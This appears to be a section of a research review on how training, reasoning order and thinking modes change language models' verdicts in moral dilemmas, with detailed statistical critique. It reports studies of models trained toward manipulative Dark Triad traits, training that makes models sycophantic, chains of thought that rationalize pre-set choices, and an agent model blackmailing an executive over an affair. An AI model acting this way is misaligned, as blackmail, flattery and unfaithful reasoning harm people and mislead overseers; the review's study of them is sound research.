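Training toward virtue ethics lowered the virtue score, so the best checkpoint was the starting one. An and Du suggest that the base model already leaned toward virtue ethics, perhaps because of its pretraining data, which left little to gain. GRPO does stop training a model on which action to choose once all its responses choose the same one, but that would explain a level score better than a falling one.

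The starting model also had room to improve. Since each share lies between 0 and 1, the utilitarian model's scores imply that τ was no more than about 0.24. The starting model therefore chose the virtue action at most 25 percentage points more often than the action favored by either rival theory. A model that always chose the virtue action would have had an average lead of at least 50 points, because at least one of the other two theories disagreed with virtue ethics in every dilemma.

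The starting scores don't show that the base model favoured virtue ethics either. An and Du measured them before GRPO but apparently after the SFT stage, when the model had already learned from Claude's examples. Using equal numbers of examples from each theory doesn't make that stage neutral. With two actions and three theories, two theories always side against the third, so the model may have learned to choose the majority's action. Suppose utilitarianism stood alone in 20 of the 50 test dilemmas, deontology in 20 and virtue ethics in 10. A model that always followed the majority would choose the virtue action 40 times and the utilitarian and deontological actions 30 times each. It would seem to favour virtue ethics without giving any weight to character. Testing Qwen3-4B-Base before SFT would help show whether it already favoured virtue ethics.

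*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training that uses five ethical frameworks, including Kantian deontology and utilitarianism, rather than aiming at one theory. The researchers extracted conflicts between two duties from four classical works and used a logic solver to check that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The researchers then paired each conflict with all five frameworks so that the model practised arguing about the same facts from contrasting principles. According to the paper's subtitle, the training makes models "decisive but pliable". If so, a model that gives firmer verdicts after training has not necessarily acquired a stable outlook.

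### Kantian training and utilitarian verdicts

A model trained on a moral theory can also give verdicts that the theory's name would not suggest. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do so. They trained one copy to maximize its own payoff and another to balance its own payoff against a Kantian consideration, roughly what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

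The self-interested and Kantian copies both consistently endorsed saving more lives in driverless-car dilemmas. They differed on buying a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. The self-interested copy became less willing to buy one if family members would be on board, while the Kantian copy's answer didn't depend on who the passengers were.

Judged only by the verdicts about whom to save, the two kinds of training appeared to have the same effect. The "Kantian" model gave utilitarian verdicts, which is understandable because asking what would happen if everyone did the same can favour a policy of saving the most lives. That question has little to do with the rule against using a person as a means, which makes the footbridge case difficult for a deontologist.

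### Training on personality questionnaires

A model can also accept more harm in sacrificial dilemmas without becoming more concerned about saving lives. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to give models the antisocial traits psychologists call the Dark Triad: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends).

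The researchers trained the models on personality questionnaires, using the answers that give the highest possible score for a trait. For example, the Machiavellian answer to "Honesty is the best policy in all cases" was "strongly disagree". The Machiavellian set had only 36 items, the narcissistic set 40 and the psychopathic set 64, although the researchers dropped 20 of the psychopathic items for OpenAI's models because they violated the company's policies. A fourth set combined all three traits. Half the answers in each set were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so the models weren't simply learning to agree.

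The researchers trained seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on each set and compared them with the original versions. They call the originals "base models", but all seven were released chat models that had already been through post-training. The study therefore can't show whether a model that was only pretrained would accept more or less harm than a chat model.

Lulla and colleagues used two kinds of dilemma, which psychologists had developed to separate utilitarian from deontological influences on people's judgments. In an incongruent dilemma, utilitarianism and deontology disagree, as when pushing a stranger off a bridge would save five people. In a congruent dilemma, they agree that the harm is wrong. An invented example is pushing the stranger to stop a trolley from crushing five empty bicycles. A model that became more utilitarian should therefore accept more harm in incongruent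 dilemmas but no more in congruent ones.

The fine-tuned models accepted more harm in both kinds of dilemma. Psychologists analyse such results with a simple probability model. The respondent follows the utilitarian consideration with probability U, accepting harm only in incongruent dilemmas. Otherwise, the respondent follows the rule against harm with probability D, rejecting harm in both kinds. If neither applies, the respondent accepts harm in both. The rate of accepting harm is then (1 − U)(1 − D) in congruent dilemmas and U + (1 − U)(1 − D) in incongruent ones, so U is the difference between the two rates. D is the rate of rejecting harm in incongruent dilemmas divided by 1 − U. The last two columns below show U and D calculated from the average rates that Lulla and colleagues report.

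| Models | Harm accepted, congruent | Harm accepted, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.3% | 49.6% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Combined Dark Triad | 44.3% | 71.9% | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellian | 54.0% | 71.2% | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Psychopathic | 50.2% | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Narcissistic | 40.3% | 67.5% | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The utilitarian component stayed the same or fell, while the component measuring rejection of harm dropped sharply in every case. A researcher using only the incongruent dilemmas would have seen acceptance rise by about 20 points and might have reported that the models had become more utilitarian. This clearly illustrates Kahane's objection that accepting a sacrifice need not reflect concern for everyone's welfare. Earlier results could be checked the same way, since none of the comparisons between GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning models included congruent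 dilemmas.

The models resemble people less closely than Lulla and colleagues suggest. Among their human participants, accepting harm in incongruent dilemmas predicted higher Machiavellianism, and accepting it in congruent dilemmas added almost nothing to that prediction. In the models, Machiavellian training had its largest effect on congruent dilemmas.

Some of the change in the models' answers may not reflect a change in moral outlook. The researchers acknowledge that the fine-tuned models became worse at following instructions. A model that answered at random would accept harm half the time, close to the Machiavellian and psychopathic models' rates in congruent dilemmas. Random answers can't explain the rise from 50% to about 70% in incongruent dilemmas, but a stronger tendency to say "yes" could raise the rates in both kinds. The researchers also used a system prompt telling the model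 that it simulated personality profiles and should emulate the relevant traits. If that prompt accompanied the dilemmas too, the models may have been following an instruction to play a character.

Lulla and colleagues emphasize that the training items contained no instructions to endorse harm. But the required answers included agreeing with "I am willing to be unethical if I believe it will help me succeed" and disagreeing with "I usually feel guilty when I hurt others". Such answers are fairly close to accepting harm in a dilemma.

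### Side effects of training on one value

Developers usually train models toward qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, not toward moral theories or personality traits. Training on one such quality can change others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on parts of existing preference datasets that expressed a chosen value. The models also began to express related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Whichever value the researchers chose, the models became more validating and sycophantic.

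In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects on a much larger scale. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. For 49 of them, they found enough suitable examples in public preference datasets to assemble 4,000 pairs in which one response clearly expressed the value better. They first gave four base models SFT on examples chosen to be neutral about all 66 values, then used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on each value.

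The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values lead to different replies. In one, a gardener who has read conflicting advice demands a definite yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost. If a model's adherence to a value, rated from 0 to 1, rises from a to a′, its score is (a′ − a)/(1 − a), the share of the possible improvement achieved. If adherence falls, the score is (a′ − a)/a. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.5.

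For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average score on the value being trained was 0.33. The average absolute change on other values was 0.18, so side effects were more than half as large as the intended effect. In the worst case, training on one value removed 79% of the model's adherence to another.

Chance probably explains little of this shift, since each value appeared in more than 300 scenarios on average. But Liu and colleagues compared each trained copy only with the SFT model it started from, so some of the shift may come from DPO on any preference data. Training another copy on randomly chosen pairs would show how much.

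The side effects of DPO were similar across the four models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. Correlations between the DPO results and those of a parallel set of SFT runs were only 0.58 to 0.69, so the pattern depended more on the kind of training than on the model. Because the SFT runs used newly generated data, the difference could come from either the method or the examples. Similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted whether changing one would change the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The best predictors, which used the models' internal activations, reached 0.45.

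These scenarios are about how an assistant should reply, so they don't show whether training on a single value changes a model's verdicts in sacrificial dilemmas. It plausibly could. One of the 66 values is presenting several ethical perspectives fairly, which might make a model more likely to not give a verdict on a trolley problem. Another is preferring reversible outcomes to irreversible ones, which might favour inaction. An easy way to test this would be to give the 49 trained copies of each model a set of congruent and incongruent dilemmas.

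### From what training can do to what it did

When Liu and colleagues searched for training pairs, a judge model rated the two responses as clearly different on at least one of the 66 values in 82% of the 334,610 pairs examined. The figure was 93% for UltraFeedback and 86% for HH-RLHF, the two datasets in which Bhatia and colleagues had found little difference between the values of paired responses. These findings are compatible because many of the 66 values concern an assistant's manner, such as avoiding padding, and two responses can differ in manner while taking the same side on an issue such as immigration. Ordinary preference data could therefore change dilemma answers indirectly, by changing how readily a model hedges or commits to an answer, even if few pairs contain responses that disagree about whom to save.

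A strong, consistent training signal can make a model utilitarian, but this doesn't establish that a released model's utilitarian verdicts came from its post-training. An and Du rewarded the utilitarian action directly, and Liu and colleagues trained each copy of a model on pairs chosen because they favoured one value. An ordinary dataset mixes thousands of pairs that favour different values, and their effects may cancel out. The verdicts could also come from the many discussions of trolley problems in the model's pretraining text. To trace them to post-training, researchers would have to start with the ordinary data, remove the examples they suspect of causing the verdicts, repeat the training and see whether the verdicts change.

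## Reasoning before the verdict, after it, and in reasoning-trained models

Researchers can change a model's verdicts without retraining it by changing when it writes its reasoning. Samway and colleagues tested this with MoralLens, their set of driverless-car dilemmas. One prompt asked models to think step by step and then choose A or B, while the other asked them to choose first and give their reasoning afterwards.

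### Choosing first and reasoning first

To make models choose before reasoning, the researchers first swapped the two headings in the reply format, but most replies still began with the "Scratchpad" section. They suspected that this word leads models to think step by step, so they changed it to "Reasoning" in the choice-first version. The two prompts therefore differ in a heading as well as in order, though the order is much more likely to have caused the differences below.

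The table gives averages over the tested models. UTILITY again measures how often a model saves the larger group. CDGAP is positive when the stated rationales lean consequentialist and negative when they lean deontological.

| Dilemmas | UTILITY, choice first | UTILITY, reasoning first | CDGAP, choice first | CDGAP, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.641 | 0.792 | 0.230 | 0.052 |
| Age | 0.610 | 0.783 | 0.576 | 0.364 |
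| Gender | 0.672 | 0.820 | −0.003 | −0.143 |
| Social status | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.103 | −0.042 |
| Fitness | 0.648 | 0.795 | 0.243 | 0.028 |

When models reasoned before giving a verdict, they chose to save the larger group 79% of the time instead of 64%, and the increase was similar in all four categories. Although their verdicts were more utilitarian, their rationales appealed less to outcomes in every category.

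In the second result, reasoning written before the verdict is more deontological than an explanation written after it. Samway and colleagues summarize this by saying that chains of thought tend to favour deontological principles, but the average for those chains of thought, 0.052, is slightly on the consequentialist side of zero. The average is positive because of the age dilemmas, where a model can appeal to the years of life that a young person would lose, which the researchers class as a consequentialist rationale. The average over the other three categories is about −0.05, so whether chains of thought lean deontological on balance depends on how many age dilemmas the test contains.

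CDGAP and UTILITY can move in opposite directions because only CDGAP includes the dilemmas with equal groups. Suppose the car must kill either five doctors or five homeless people. A model that answers first and chooses to save the doctors must then justify that choice, and the obvious justification is that doctors are useful to society. A model that reasons first can note that the groups are the same size, say that every life has equal worth, and pick a group at random. The researchers classify that rationale as deontological, so it counts toward CDGAP but doesn't affect UTILITY. The judge model found only 1.7 rationales per reply on average, so one appeal to equality can change a reply's score considerably.

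### Why the order might matter

Samway and colleagues suggest that a model which has to choose immediately relies on associations from training, such as those between kinds of people and how much they are worth saving, and then justifies its choice by appealing to outcomes. If the model reasons first, it can override the association and, in their example, save five criminals instead of one doctor.

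If that were the main cause, the gain would probably be largest in the dilemmas about social status, which set doctors and executives against criminals and homeless people. Instead, it was smallest there (0.137, against 0.173 for age and 0.148 for gender). A gain this even across categories fits better with a cause that has little to do with who the people are, though models may have equally strong associations with age and gender.

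One such cause is that written steps make the number of lives more prominent. Once a model has written "saving the larger group would minimize harm", the letter for that group becomes a much more probable continuation. A model that must give the letter first has the same numbers in its prompt, but it hasn't yet generated any text saying that they matter.

Another possible cause is that models less often pick a letter without regard to the dilemma, which could also explain some of the gains after DPO. Suppose a model saves the larger group 90% of the time when its answer depends on the dilemma. Cutting the share of arbitrary answers from 65% to 27% would then raise UTILITY from 0.64 to 0.79, which is the whole observed gain, without any change in how the model weighs lives. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of dilemmas about honesty, offers some support for this explanation, reporting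 that more reasoning generally reduces recency bias, a preference for the option listed last.

Himmelreich similarly concludes that reasoning makes OpenAI's models' answers to the switch case more decisive rather than more utilitarian. In MoralLens, a model that only became more decisive would score higher on UTILITY if it already leaned toward the larger group.

The extra length of the reply is a less likely explanation. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) found that asking two models to think about what was at stake shifted their choices more than giving them a non-moral task of the same length. But those choices involved incentives to break a norm, not groups of different sizes.

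Refusals could also have affected the comparison without showing up in the scores. The researchers allowed ten attempts per dilemma, so a model that refused half of all requests would have left only about one dilemma in a thousand unanswered. If reasoning first made a model refuse more often when the larger group consisted of criminals, for instance, its score would come only from the attempts in which it did not refuse. Samway and colleagues say that most unusable replies were formatting failures, but they also noticed that subtle prompt changes could have a fairly large effect on how often models gave a usable reply.

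### Six reasoning models and their counterparts

Samway and colleagues then compared each of six reasoning models that have visible chains of thought with the most similar ordinary model they could find. They gave the ordinary models the reasoning-first prompt. They asked the reasoning models only for a verdict, since these models write a chain of thought anyway, and the judge classified that chain of thought. A "T" marks Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode on. The changes in brackets are calculated from unrounded scores.

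| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | UTILITY | CDGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ 32B | 0.77 to 0.93 (+0.16) | −0.09 to 0.18 (+0.27) |
| Qwen 3 30B A3B | Qwen 3 30B A3B T | 0.92 to 0.94 (+0.02) | −0.04 to 0.13 (+0.17) |
| Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 32B T | 0.95 to 1.00 (+0.05) | −0.23 to −0.01 (+0.22) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 Llama 8B | 0.58 to 0.87 (+0.29) | −0.08 to 0.26 (+0.34) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | R1 Llama 70B | 0.74 to 0.99 (+0.25) | −0.12 to −0.09 (+0.03) |
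| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.94 to 0.96 (+0.02) | 0.09 to 0.05 (−0.05) |

UTILITY rose in all six pairs (t-test, p = 0.043) and CDGAP rose in five (p = 0.041). The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the reasoning models better at numerical trade-offs.

Both p-values are fragile. A t-test on six differences depends on their being roughly normally distributed, and six are too few to check that. A sign test, which uses only the direction of each change, gives p = 0.03 for UTILITY but p = 0.22 for CDGAP. Dropping the Llama 8B pair raises the t-test's p-value for UTILITY to about 0.09. The pairs are also not independent, because all six reasoning models come from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and DeepSeek made the two Llama-based ones by fine-tuning Llama models on text generated by R1.

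Those two Llama pairs also fit poorly with the reinforcement learning explanation. They show the largest gains in UTILITY, yet DeepSeek used only SFT to create their reasoning models. These models may have learned to compare numbers by imitating R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, but in that case examples of the right kind of reasoning were enough.

Three of the ordinary models already scored 0.92 or more, which left them little room to improve. Small gains in those pairs could therefore reflect either a large effect that the test could not measure or no effect. Each score is based on 1,600 verdicts, so sampling error alone could account for most of a 0.02 difference.

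Only the two Qwen 3 pairs compare a model with itself. In the other pairs, the two models also differ in their training data, and QwQ's counterpart belongs to the general Qwen 2.5 line. The Qwen 3 comparisons also changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The researchers followed the developers' advice and ran reasoning models at 0.6, compared with 1.0 for ordinary models. Temperature divides the log-odds between two tokens, so a model that chose the larger group 80% of the time at 1.0 would choose it 91% of the time at 0.6. This calculation treats the verdict as a single draw and ignores how temperature affects the reasoning before it, but it shows that a lower temperature could produce a gain of a few points without any change in the model's moral judgment.

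Asking ordinary models to reason before choosing lowered their CDGAP, which means their stated reasons became more deontological. But reasoning models mostly had a higher CDGAP than ordinary models that reasoned first, so their stated reasons were more consequentialist. The direction of the effect in this study therefore depends on whether one changes the order of the reply or the model. Only UTILITY moved in the same direction in both comparisons.

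Some of the rise may come from the kind of text the judge had to classify. An ordinary model's scratchpad is a short statement of reasons that the user will read. A reasoning model's chain of thought can be much longer and more repetitive, and may count the people in each group several times before mentioning anything else. This repetition could lead the judge to list "save the most lives" first, where it has the most weight in CDGAP. The researchers' small check of the judge against human labels included no reasoning models.

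### Which reasons go with which verdicts

If stated reasons produce verdicts, models that state different reasons should choose differently. Samway and colleagues correlated each model's UTILITY with how often it used each rationale. Models that often appealed to the number of lives had high UTILITY, as expected, but so did models that often appealed to egalitarianism, one of the rationales classed as deontological.

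They suggest that the models which save the larger group consider the value of every life as well as the number of lives. That is plausible, but a correlation across models can't show that any one model combined the two considerations. A model could score high on both measures by citing equality only when the groups are the same size and the number of lives only when the sizes differ. More capable models also had higher UTILITY under both prompts, and if they also mention equality more often, that alone would produce the correlation.

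The correlations were generally stronger for reasoning written before the verdict than for explanations written after it. Samway and colleagues infer that the earlier reasoning more faithfully reflects how a model decides, though they acknowledge that they can't establish causation. Within a single reply, only the words before a verdict can influence it, which gives the inference some support. But the correlation could be just as strong if the choice of which group to save were settled from the start and the model then wrote reasons to match before stating its verdict.

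In one of the paper's sample replies, the model's verdict does not match its reasoning. The model had to save either five men or five homeless people. It wrote that a random choice would be the least biased and that saving the group of higher social standing might be marginally better, then chose to save the homeless people. The judge labelled the reasoning as a random choice together with a wish to help the disadvantaged, which is close to the opposite of what the model had written. Such mismatches and labelling errors both weaken the correlations, but nobody knows how common they are.

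Sorting each reply into a few rationales also hides how much the reasoning shifts within a reply. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B work through 1,200 moral questions in four steps. Another model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and only about one reply in six kept the same one throughout.

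All three models moved toward utilitarianism at the third step, but only Qwen stayed with it at the fourth, when the models drew their conclusions. GPT-5 returned to deontology and Llama to virtue ethics, so the reasoning did not consistently become more utilitarian as it went on. Huang and colleagues concede that the third step's instruction to evaluate the situation "from multiple perspectives" may have invited the models to weigh harms and benefits.

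A modest change of emphasis can also be enough to make a model switch from one leading theory to another. The leading theory at a step most often had only about 35 of the 100 points, when an even split would give each theory 20. The researchers' automatic scorer rated most of the switches unjustified, but human annotators judged 94% of those they examined logically justified, so it is unclear whether the models were switching without good reason or considering several sides of a question.

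### Kohlberg's stages

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a much older classification of moral reasons. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed that people's moral reasoning develops through six stages, grouped into three levels. The stage depends on how someone justifies an answer. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz considers stealing a drug that could save his dying wife. Someone who says that Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison is reasoning at the first stage, while someone who appeals to a universal right to life is reasoning near the top.

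The researchers gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz's and the trolley problem. They used three prompts: a plain question, a request to reason step by step, and a request to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned a stage to each of the more than 600 replies.

| Level | Typical reasons | Models' replies | People, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional (stages 1–2) | Punishment, self-interest | 1% | 15% |
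| Conventional (stages 3–4) | Others' expectations, rules | 13% | 65% |
| Post-conventional (stages 5–6) | Abstract principles, universal ethics | 86% | 20% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no statistically significant difference. The average stage was 5.20 for the plain question, 5.48 for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 for the philosopher prompt (p = 0.15). A difference of 0.4 between prompts isn't trivial, since the averages for the 13 models span only one stage, from 5.00 to 6.00, and a larger study might well detect it. Reasoning models did not consistently score higher than other models. Qwen3-235B in its thinking mode had the highest average, but DeepSeek R1 averaged 5.33, lower than the ordinary chat model DeepSeek V3.1, which averaged 5.50.

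Kasat and colleagues propose that alignment training teaches models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that leads people to talk that way. They call this explanation *moral ventriloquism*. A serious difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers reward in preference training, so a high score may reflect the scale more than the models. The judges were also language models with preference training, and nobody compared their classifications with human ones.

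Their evidence that preference training is responsible is weak, because they tested no base models or checkpoints. The closest they have to a control is Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming. They say it had less training on moral replies and reached a lower stage than its general-purpose counterparts. It averaged 5.33, which is lower than Qwen3-80B (5.67) but higher than the general-purpose Qwen3-32B (5.00) and GPT-4o (5.22).

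The researchers also classified each choice as breaking or following a rule. The models almost always broke the rule in the trolley problem, which presumably means diverting the trolley, and in dilemmas about stolen food and a broken promise. They almost always followed it in a dilemma about whether a doctor should tell the truth. Results for the lifeboat and Heinz dilemmas fell in between. Yet the average stage of their reasons only ranged from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. The models gave nearly the same kinds of reasons for opposite choices, so the dilemma predicts a model's verdict far better than the stage of its reasons does.

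The strong overall association they found between stage and choice seems to contradict this. Cramér's V was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). But differences between the dilemmas could produce such a figure. If every model cited stage 6 reasons and broke the rule in one dilemma, and cited stage 5 reasons and followed the rule in another, V would be 1 even though stage would not help predict choice within either dilemma. Calculating V separately for each dilemma would show whether this explains the result, but with about 54 replies per model, nearly all at two stages, there may not be enough variation to do it well.

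Kasat and colleagues also describe what they call *moral decoupling*, in which some models gave high-stage reasons for low-stage choices. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B. They suggest that reasoning training narrows the gap. But they expect post-conventional reasoning to go with breaking rules, and it need not. A doctor can follow the rule against lying to patients out of respect for persons, which is a post-conventional reason. A person or model that follows a rule for such a reason isn't being inconsistent.

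They go too far in the other direction when they say that the models respond indistinguishably to different problems and so aren't reasoning about them at all. Their own figures show the models breaking the rule almost every time in one dilemma and following it almost every time in another. The justifications hardly changed in style.

### Whether the written reasoning produces the verdict

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. For a moral verdict, this means that the verdict depends on the written text and that the considerations in the text are the ones that made the difference. A model could meet the first condition without meeting the second.

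*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning with criteria written by philosophers, directly tests whether a model's verdict depends on its chain of thought. The researchers recorded which of two actions each of three reasoning models chose in 30 dilemmas. They then replaced the model's chain of thought with an argument of about 500 words by a human expert and asked for the verdict again. When the expert argued for the model's original choice, the verdict changed in 1.3% to 9.6% of cases. When the expert argued for the other action, it changed in 80.7% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, 92.3% for DeepSeek R1, and 84% for the third model, which is called a Qwen model in the text but GPT-5 mini in the table of results.

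*MoReBench* concludes that chains of thought are probably faithful in this setting. The experiment does show that these models respond to text put in place of their reasoning, which counts against the idea that the reasoning has no effect on the answer. But it doesn't show that a model's own reasoning produced its original verdict. A model could settle on an answer as soon as it has read the dilemma, then write whatever supports it. Given a persuasive essay for the other side in its own voice, this model might still switch, because the essay is now the best guide to how the text should continue. It would then get the same score as a model that had worked its answer out.

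To tell these apart, researchers have to look for a decision before the reasoning begins. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think* for choices about whether to call an external tool such as a search engine. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and it could often predict the choice with high confidence before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the activations in the direction associated with the opposite choice flipped the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the behaviour flipped, the model often rationalized the new choice in its chain of thought instead of resisting it.

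Moral verdicts may not work the same way. Deciding whether to use a search engine may take little reasoning, and even there the lowest figure means that some early decisions were easy to predict but hard to reverse. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) also warns that a successful probe just before a model writes the name of an option may be detecting the next word and not a decision. At that point the model's activations must contain what it needs to write the name, whether or not it has settled on the option. This is less of a concern for a probe applied before any reasoning, when the answer is still many words away.

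A simpler approach is to remove the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two such tests, one that compares accuracy with and without a chain of thought and another that replaces the chain with an ellipsis. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the text to reach it. The choice-first prompt in MoralLens is a rough equivalent for moral dilemmas. Mean UTILITY differed by 0.15 between the two orders, so at least 15% of the verdicts on unequal groups must have depended on whether the model reasoned first. For the rest, the reasoning may only have justified a verdict the model would have given anyway.

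Even the 15% might not all be due to the content of the reasoning. *Think Before You Lie* examined cases in which reasoning changed a model's answer, and forced the model to answer at each sentence boundary in its chain of thought to find out when the answer changed. It also measured how often the instruction to reason alone flipped the answer, before the model had written a sentence. The same test would be easy to run on MoralLens by making the model answer with a letter immediately after the word "Scratchpad".

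*Thought Branches* (2025) examined which sentences in a chain of thought affect a model's decision. In one scenario, a model working as an agent learns of an executive's affair and can use it to blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences into the chain of thought and measured the change in how often the model went on to commit blackmail. Statements about the value of self-preservation had almost no effect, although they look like the motive. Sentences that identified the leverage the affair provided, or that laid out a plan, had more effect. The paper concludes that the statements about self-preservation were rationalizations after the fact.

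If the sentences that determine the verdict in the driverless-car dilemmas are also different from those that state a moral rationale, that would explain why UTILITY and CDGAP moved in opposite directions when models reasoned first. A plain sentence such as "Group B has five people" might influence the verdict most, while a judge classifies "every life has equal worth". Counting moral rationales would then measure the least influential part of the text. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by deleting each kind of sentence from MoralLens replies and asking for the verdict again.

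A longer or more careful-looking chain of thought also doesn't mean that the verdict depends on it more. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave four reasoning models the same moral scenarios in three question formats. Where the chain of thought included visible self-checking under all three formats, the verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where it never did. The paper calls the reasoning of QwQ, one of the six reasoning models in the MoralLens comparison, performative because it repeatedly included "but wait" without reaching consistent conclusions. A more charitable explanation is that hard cases cause both the checking and the disagreement.

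## Reasoning switched on and off in the same model

Only two of the six pairs in the MoralLens comparison consist of the same model with and without reasoning. Many newer models have a setting that turns the chain of thought on or off, so researchers can give one model the same dilemma both ways.

### What the switch holds fixed

The model uses the same trained weights whether reasoning is on or off. A difference in verdicts therefore can't come from differences in model size, pretraining text or safety examples, any of which could explain the gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, compares the two settings in three Claude models and Qwen3 32B, but leaves out OLMo 3.1 because its Think and Instruct versions have separate weights.

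The design also misses the effect of training a model to produce a chain of thought, because the model has had that training even when its reasoning is off. Suppose a chat model saves the larger group in 60% of dilemmas, and that after reasoning training it does so in 80% with reasoning off and 85% with reasoning on. Comparing the two settings would show the five-point effect of using a chain of thought, but not the 20 points that training added under both.

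Turning reasoning off may not remove it completely either. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), developers typically build the switch by adding control tokens to prompts and applying supervised fine-tuning, so "off" is a learned behaviour. On a set of contest mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 11,394 tokens with reasoning on and 4,062 with it off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that models with such a switch wrote longer and more reflective replies in the off setting than an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Models with reasoning switched off probably reason less on moral questions that require a short, fixed-format reply than on mathematics problems.

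The temperature can also change when reasoning is switched on or off, as it did in the two Qwen 3 pairs. In *HireWatch* (2026), a test of compliance with employment law, turning on reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.6 meant raising the temperature from 0 to 1.

### Five models and 100 scenarios

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, used the switch on five models and 100 moral scenarios. The scenarios fall into five categories:

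- 15 trolley problems and similar cases.
- 25 cases about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt treats as foundations of morality.
- 20 cases that form ten pairs, each describing one situation in two ways.
- 30 cases that form ten triplets, each varying a person's background, such as their nationality or occupation.
- 10 current issues, such as autonomous weapons and the editing of human embryos' genes.

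Each model answered every scenario three times under each setting. It had to judge whether the act was permissible, rate its confidence, choose one of six labels for its ethical framework (such as "utilitarian" or "deontological"), and give brief reasons. Of the 3,000 requests, 2,963 produced a usable reply. Madur took the majority answer from each set of three replies and counted how often that answer changed when reasoning was on. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

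| Model | Change of setting | Mean reasoning tokens when on | Verdicts changed | Framework labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off to a limit of 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% (0–3) | 9% (4–15) |
| GPT-5.5 | none to medium | 84 | 6% (2–11) | 11% (5–18) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | minimal to low | 532 | 1% (0–3) | 10% (4–16) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | off to on | 912 | 8% (3–14) | 19% (12–27) |
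| Qwen3.5-397B | off to on | 2,639 | 9% (4–15) | 15% (8–22) |

These changes are smaller than the effect of order in MoralLens, where at least 15% of verdicts on unequal groups depended on whether the model reasoned first. The two tests are otherwise alike, since Madur's reply format put the verdict before the reasons, so a model that followed it with reasoning off had to choose before explaining. The scenarios may account for the difference. With reasoning off, all five models already agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios, including the switch case, and a verdict that every model gives without reasoning is probably harder to change.

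Madur reports how many verdicts changed but not in which direction, so the study can't show whether reasoning made the models more likely to favor sacrificing one person to save five.

### How much reasoning, and how much chance

Claude's 33 tokens of reasoning amount to a sentence or two, so its 1% rate is evidence that a very short chain of thought rarely changed its verdicts, but doesn't show what a long one would do. Gemini's rate is also hard to interpret because, as Madur acknowledges, its "minimal" setting still allows a little reasoning. For GPT-5.5, the study went straight from no reasoning to medium, although it describes the settings as each provider's lightest.

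Qwen's chains of thought were 80 times as long as Claude's, so we can't use the table to rank the models by how much reasoning affects them. Length doesn't explain the whole pattern, since GPT-5.5 changed six verdicts with 84 tokens and Gemini changed one with 532. Huang's finding that models often don't produce the reasoning they are prompted for is another reason to check how much a model wrote.

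Some verdicts would have changed even without switching reasoning on or off. Under the same setting, a model's three replies disagreed on between 0 and 7 of the 100 scenarios. If a model were equally likely to give either verdict on seven scenarios, a second set of three replies under the same setting would reverse the majority on three or four of them. Chance could easily explain the one change each in Claude and Gemini, and a good part of GPT-5.5's six. DeepSeek's eight changes and Qwen's nine are harder to explain by chance.

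But Madur ran those two models, and Gemini, at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most probable token. Three matching replies are therefore weak evidence of a firm verdict, because a model with a 51% preference would give the same answer as one with 99%. If the preference is weak, a small change in the text before the verdict could reverse it, whatever the text was about.

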